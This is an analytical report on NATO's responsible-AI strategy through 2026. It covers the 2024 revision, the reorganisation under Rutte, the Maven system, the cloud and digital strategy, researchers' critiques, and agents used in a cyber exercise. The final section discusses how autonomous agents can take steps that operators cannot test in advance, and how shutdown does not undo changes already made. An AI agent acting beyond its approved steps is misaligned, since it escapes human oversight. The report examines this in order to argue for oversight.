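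GC REAIM, a commission the Dutch government launched in 2023, reached similar conclusions in *Responsible by Design*, which called for designers and armies to take account of context in design, testing and deployment. Some Allies have gone further on their own. In Britain, each part of the Ministry of Defence has nominated a senior leader to be responsible for the ethical use of AI, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). By late 2024 the Pentagon had an interactive online checklist for developers and was preparing a version for allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* (2024). If NATO's own standard remains unfinished, smaller Allies may well adopt American instructions, much as NATO adopted American wording in 2021.

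### The revised strategy of July 2024

Van Weel announced in November 2023 that NATO would review the strategy the following year and add language on generative AI. By May 2024, his division described the purpose of the revision as "accelerating responsible adoption". His own interests had also shifted toward speed, which was his main subject in an interview that month, published in *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?* (Hawser, 2024). He said armies needed equipment that they could buy today, use tomorrow and throw away in six months, "like the drones in Ukraine", but companies could wait 16 years for a contract. He thought military culture would be harder to change than procurement. Buying at that speed would leave less time for the testing that the reliability principle requires, especially if each new drone came with new software.

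Allied leaders endorsed the revised strategy at their Washington summit, and NATO released a summary on 10 July. The six principles did not change. Changing them would have required another negotiation, now among 32 governments.

NATO also kept the four aims, with small changes. In 2021 it had wanted to speed up adoption through "proposals" for uses of AI, and now it wanted to deliver them. It added managing risks to the aim of protecting its own AI. The last aim now referred to "adversarial" use of AI rather than malicious use by states and others.

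The most visible change was a list of nine desired outcomes. The 2021 strategy had six, but NATO never published them, so outsiders cannot tell which of the nine are new. The published list contains no deadlines or numerical targets, and most of the outcomes are hard for outsiders to measure.

| Desired outcome | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| More uses of AI in NATO's own bodies, in line with the principles | The number of uses, if NATO published a list |
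| "Measurable steps" to build AI into Allies' forces through NATO's defence planning | Very little, because NATO keeps each Ally's targets secret |
| A workforce that is ready for AI | How many people have had training, but not whether they are "ready" |
| More standards, assessment templates and other tools | Whether NATO has published them |
| A deeper understanding of AI and its implications | Almost nothing |
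| Parts of an Alliance-wide testing system, using DIANA's test centres | Which centres test AI against the principles, if they report it |
| Growing interoperability between all AI systems | Results of joint exercises, if NATO releases them |
| A greater contribution to international norms | NATO's statements and meetings, but not their effect |
| Measures to deal with combinations of AI and other new technologies | Whether NATO has published any |

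NATO described only one outcome as measurable, and the public cannot measure it. The tools and the test centres are the best places to look for progress, because companies have to know about a standard or a testing service to use it.

The testing system would provide checks similar to those van Weel had described in December 2021. Test centres would have to be able to determine whether an application was safe and met the principles. But nearly three years after the first strategy, NATO wrote that it needed to better understand which testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies existed.

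The revision did not resolve how the reliability principle applies to generative AI. NATO distinguished narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from large models that can do many things, and called it "vital" to use the new technologies as soon as possible where they applied. Yet the principle still requires "explicit, well-defined use cases". Software that looks for tanks fits this requirement easily, but a staff officer could use a single chatbot to translate a report, summarise intelligence and draft an order. An army could approve and test each task separately and forbid the rest, but it would lose some of the model's usefulness and have to monitor what people typed. Or it could define the use as "office work", which is too broad to test properly. The published text does not specify which approach the principle requires.

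NATO had mentioned disinformation in 2021, but only as a way for opponents to make the public distrust military AI. The revised text is much broader, covering the use of AI to influence elections, divide societies and demoralise armed forces, as well as gender-based violence that technology makes easier. NATO (2024) presented these as newly identified concerns. The summary proposes little in response beyond more foresight and analysis.

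NATO also gave data more attention. It called good data a precondition for reliable AI and noted that public data for training models might become scarcer. It also raised large models' energy use and the difficulty of using civilian products in military settings. It expected workers to be retrained, jobs to change and technical experts to work more closely with military units. In these passages, NATO mostly identified problems and left the solutions for later.

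The revision also tied responsible adoption to the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", presumably the one of March 2024, which covers only non-military AI. As in 2021, the public text does not mention autonomous weapons.

### Who was in charge

Van Weel led the division during nearly all of this work. NATO changed his title from emerging security challenges to innovation, hybrid and cyber in January 2024, and he became Dutch minister of justice and security on 2 July, according to his official Dutch CV. The staff must have largely finished the revised strategy by then, since the leaders endorsed it the following week. Ellermann-Kingombe took over the division in September, after the endorsement.

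James Appathurai, a Canadian who had been NATO's spokesperson from 2004 to 2010, became deputy head in September 2021 and held the post throughout. He probably ran the division over the summer, but no available source calls him its acting head. USSC's *Cyber threats, disinformation and sabotage* still gives his title as "Deputy Assistant Secretary General" at a public forum in August, as does a release from NATO (2024) for a meeting in Sydney on 4 September. NATO's staff probably just copied the phrase in his official biography, NATO's *James Appathurai* (2024), that calls him the Secretary General's "primary advisor" on innovation, which was the head's role. The same phrase appears in van Weel's biography from January, and it was still in Appathurai's in December, after Ellermann-Kingombe had taken over.

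Loutas was responsible for data and AI policy, so he worked more directly on the subject than either man. He publicly explained the principles and the Board. NATO did not say who drafted the revision, and how much Loutas contributed to it is unknown.

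## Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe and the revised strategy since September 2024

Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe took office in September 2024, two months after Allied leaders endorsed the revised AI strategy, so his task has been to carry out a strategy that others wrote. He is a Danish diplomat with degrees in economics and international business. According to NATO's *Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe*, he joined the Danish foreign ministry in 1996, was later a spokesman for the European Commission, and served as ambassador to Afghanistan from 2016 to 2017. After two years at a consultancy, he spent five years in the Danish prime minister's office as permanent under-secretary for foreign affairs. He held that post when Denmark agreed to both AI strategies, but there is no sign that he worked on either.

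### How the post changed

Ellermann-Kingombe started with van Weel's old title, Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber, which he still held in November 2024. Mark Rutte, the former Dutch prime minister who became Secretary General in October 2024, then reorganised the headquarters. He cut its divisions from eight to six, according to a Politico report carried by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The changes were due to begin in September 2025, according to *NATO reform*, a report by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT.

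Ellermann-Kingombe's division became Cyber and Digital Transformation. Its climate and energy staff moved to the defence planning division, and innovation went to the Defence Investment Division. Ellermann-Kingombe kept responsibility for hybrid threats, and in 2025 he also became NATO's Special Coordinator for them. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO–Industry Forum 2025* (2025) shows that by 5 November 2025 the former Defence Investment Division was hosting an industry forum under its new name, Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments. Its head is Tarja Jaakkola, a former Finnish armaments director who joined NATO in the same month as Ellermann-Kingombe.

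AI policy probably moved to Jaakkola's division along with innovation. Nikos Loutas had led AI policy as director of innovation in Ellermann-Kingombe's division, according to Warsaw Security Forum's *Nikos Loutas*. But NATO's descriptions of the two assistant secretaries general do not mention AI. Ellermann-Kingombe's biography still calls him the main adviser on NATO's "innovative edge", using the same sentence as NATO's *Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe* (2024).

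Gerlinde Niehus, a former NATO official, told LRT that Rutte's reforms were meant to please President Trump. Lithuania's ambassador to NATO thought Rutte wanted a more efficient staff. Giedrimas Jeglinskas, another former official, doubted that much would change, because reorganisations tend to move the same people elsewhere. Under the reforms, one official now handles the data and networks that AI needs, while another handles the adoption of new technology.

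### What he has said

Ellermann-Kingombe has said little in public about AI. His fullest known remarks come from a talk on cloud computing at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The date is uncertain, but RUSI's *Recording* introduces him by his new title, so he gave the talk after the reorganisation.

He argued that a side no longer wins by having the most data, but by being able to "connect it, understand it and act on it first". He said China and Russia were already using AI and machine learning, and he wanted the Allies to build a common digital system quickly. The quotation appears in Briefly's *NATO's battle for cloud sovereignty*, a summary of a report in The Register. AI software can only find patterns in data it can access, and the 32 Allies keep much of theirs on separate networks. Cloud services would let them store and process it on shared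 platforms.

According to NATO, Rutte made the same case on 24 November 2025, warning that "we will fall behind" without faster cloud adoption. In a statement NATO published in August 2026, Ellermann-Kingombe called data a "strategic asset" and wanted Allies to share it under common standards while keeping national control. None of these remarks deals with hybrid threats or the limits of military AI, which van Weel had discussed at length.

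### Maven and the other purchases

The most prominent AI system that NATO has fielded since the revision is Maven Smart System NATO, made by the American company Palantir. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs NATO's computer systems, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase took six months from requirement to contract, which DefenseScoop reported was among the fastest in NATO's history. Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations, uses the system. Neither the agency nor the command is part of Ellermann-Kingombe's division.

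Maven gathers information from many sources and displays it in one place. The American version's sources include software that recognises targets in images, as *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains. NATO uses its own version for intelligence, targeting and planning. An eight-person team led by two US Army officers introduced it, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The team's director, Colonel Arnel David, said the team had connected 15 systems in less than a year.

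The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, after tests in several exercises, including one in which it automated parts of the script and the opposing forces' responses. NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it for the classified network, and David said NATO could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". These details come from the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which also includes Ellermann-Kingombe's August statement.

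Security accreditation is a separate check from the six principles. It shows that NATO trusts the system with classified information, but a secure system can still mistake a farmer's truck for a military vehicle. NATO requires AI projects in its own commands to complete a self-assessment against the principles, which the August announcement does not mention.

The principles also matter after the launch, because Maven can run different AI models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. A new model may make different mistakes on the same images, so the reliability principle would require NATO to repeat its tests whenever it changed models.

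NCIA is buying its new air command system more cautiously. On 7 July 2026 it gave contracts to Palantir, Anduril and Athea to install their data platforms at NATO for trials in realistic missions. NATO will then choose one platform, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026).

NCIA also gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that these institutions had used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in a month (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*, 2026). The figure shows heavy use but not how many weaknesses the models found. Attackers have similar tools. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that intruders had recently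 used AI to break into American and Canadian systems.

Allied leaders supported this direction at their Ankara summit on 8 July 2026. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* says they are developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models", but does not mention responsible use.

Many of the most powerful models are American, so European Allies also depend on decisions in Washington. Before the summit, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* described European frustration as the US government alternated between restricting and widening access to the models best at cyberattacks. Adoption across Europe is uneven, and *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argued that European Allies must be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. Maven's support for Mistral reduces this dependence slightly, but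 the platform itself is still American.

### Data, testing and training

The main policy text of Ellermann-Kingombe's term is the Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO published on 13 January 2026. It covers data, cloud services, networks and training up to 2035. The Digital Policy Committee, on which the Allies sit, is responsible for updating it and reporting progress to the Council. Its subject falls within his portfolio, but NATO has not said who drafted the text.

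NATO wants its digital services to use AI more widely and sooner, "with consideration for" the six principles. This is weaker than the 2024 wording, which called for new uses "adhering to" them. The change may be careless drafting, and it does not cancel the earlier commitment. Still, a project team under pressure to deliver could more easily say it had considered a principle than followed it.

The rules on national systems are stricter. Allies can normally treat the digital strategy as advice, but it becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks that NATO sets up for its operations. An Ally that ignored the standards on data labels or access controls could be unable to connect. This gives NATO some leverage over interoperability, which it lacked when it relied on voluntary standards alone. NATO has much less leverage over the responsible use of AI, because under the strategy it only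 asks Allies to consider the principles.

NATO intends to measure progress by indicators that include the share of its missions using cloud services, the number of staff with digital certificates, and the gains in effectiveness it attributes to AI. None of the indicators it names measures compliance with the principles. Gains from AI will also be hard to establish, since a headquarters that gets Maven may get more staff and better training at the same time.

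Several measures to improve access to data are under way. In November 2025 the press reported that NCIA had hired Google Cloud to provide a closed system for NATO's joint analysis and training centre with Ukraine. A year later, NATO and the US Space Force launched a marketplace for commercial space data, according to NATO (2026). But a Romanian commander said in July 2026 that NATO was behind some of its members in adopting cloud technology, according to John Hill's *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption* (2026). Allies disagree about what makes a cloud "sovereign", or under a country's own control, and this delays purchases, according to RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025).

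Testing has expanded mainly for weapons against drones. The UK Defence Journal reported Jaakkola as saying that NATO had five ranges for this, in Latvia, Finland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Italy. Companies and armies can use them to find out whether a product works under realistic threats. Such testing is part of what the reliability principle requires, but it falls short of the system of checks against all six principles that NATO promised in 2024.

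Jaakkola's division also works on speeding up the adoption of new technology. NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025 sets a limit of 24 months for bringing in new technology, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. Claudio Palestini, who heads technology adoption in the division, said that a contract's requirements could be out of date by the time NATO awarded it. Van Weel had made much the same complaint in 2024.

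The Review Board has been far less visible. Its certification standard still seems unfinished, and it appears to have published no assessment template or list of reviewed projects since the revision. The NATO Innovation Fund is one of the few organisations to have written the principles into its own rules, and it uses them to guide its investments, according to its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026).

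### What outside researchers found missing

*Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, by Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan of CSIS, identifies three obstacles: allies' systems do not exchange data easily, officials assume that AI will make war clearer, and NATO cannot enforce standards for responsible use. Reynolds and Atalan wrote after spring 2024 but discussed only the 2021 strategy, so they did not assess Maven or the revision.

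NATO officials accept the first criticism. Tom Goffus, then assistant secretary general for operations, said in late 2025 that the Allies had enough sensors to track many air threats but kept the data in incompatible systems, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). Zuber and Herr, in *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, reached a similar conclusion about intelligence data. Maven and the mandatory network standards partly address this problem.

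But connecting more systems can make the second problem worse. The drone software flagged 95 real military vehicles and 198 false ones, so about a third of its flags were right. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates checked all 293, it would confirm about 90 of the real vehicles and only 4 of the false ones, and about 96 percent of the double flags would be right. If the second report were instead an intelligence summary based on the first flag, the screen would still show two reports, but the chance that the vehicle was real would still be about a third. Maven's users therefore need to see where each report came from. Reynolds and Atalan wanted commanders to know how AI fails and to use their own judgment. NATO does plan training on working with AI, but it describes the aim as "responsible use and trust", and more trust would do harm in this example.

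NATO has offered very little in response to the third criticism. The two researchers suggested that the Review Board coordinate the creation of data sets for particular military decisions, and that NATO explain the principles more openly. There is no public sign that either has happened.

Dominika Kunertova, who had earlier written about NATO's technology policy with Herzog, published the Atlantic Council study *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* in March 2026. She worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and drew on interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and imagined future scenarios. Kunertova (2026) concluded that military AI makes the consequences of an attack on data or computers more serious but does not create wholly new kinds of weakness. She considered people the most vulnerable part of the system because they fall for deception and lose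 skills that they hand over to machines. These conclusions are expert judgments about the future, not measurements of systems in use.

NATO's January strategy already covered some of her seven recommendations. She asked for standards for continuing AI education, and NATO had planned a digital curriculum for its staff. She wanted backup systems that people had rehearsed using, and NATO had called for three fallbacks behind the main system for its most important services. She also recommended a code of conduct for dealing with AI companies, including rules for civilian engineers in war zones, but NATO has not announced one. Such a code matters more now that Palantir and OpenAI supply tools for daily work.

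Two of Kunertova's other recommendations are hard to reconcile with the six principles. She advised NATO to decide in advance who may act when there is no time to consult. This could prevent paralysis, but it would also move human judgment further from the event. She also wanted NATO's sensitive AI to be a black box to its enemies without weakening accountability inside the alliance. NATO could keep full records and show them only to its own inspectors. The public would then have to trust those inspectors, and NATO has not said who would inspect a system like Maven.

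### AI agents

NATO did not mention AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by choosing and taking a series of steps themselves, in its 2024 summary. From 2 to 6 November 2026, participants in the Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn used OpenAI's tools to build and run agents for cyber operations, according to Fox and Lion. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, an international centre that NATO accredits, organised the exercise. As of early December, NATO does not appear to have announced guidance on agents or a further revision of the strategy.

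The six principles cover all AI, including agents, but are harder to apply to agents. An agent looking for weaknesses in a network might scan it, log in to a machine, write a program and run it. Its operators can define the goal and the machines it may touch, but they cannot list every step in advance and so cannot test every step. Under the governability principle, they must be able to switch the agent off, but this would not undo changes it had already made. They could require a person to approve any step that alters a machine, but this would make the agent much slower. The organisers of Crossed Swords emphasised human oversight, but the published account does not specify which steps needed a person's approval.
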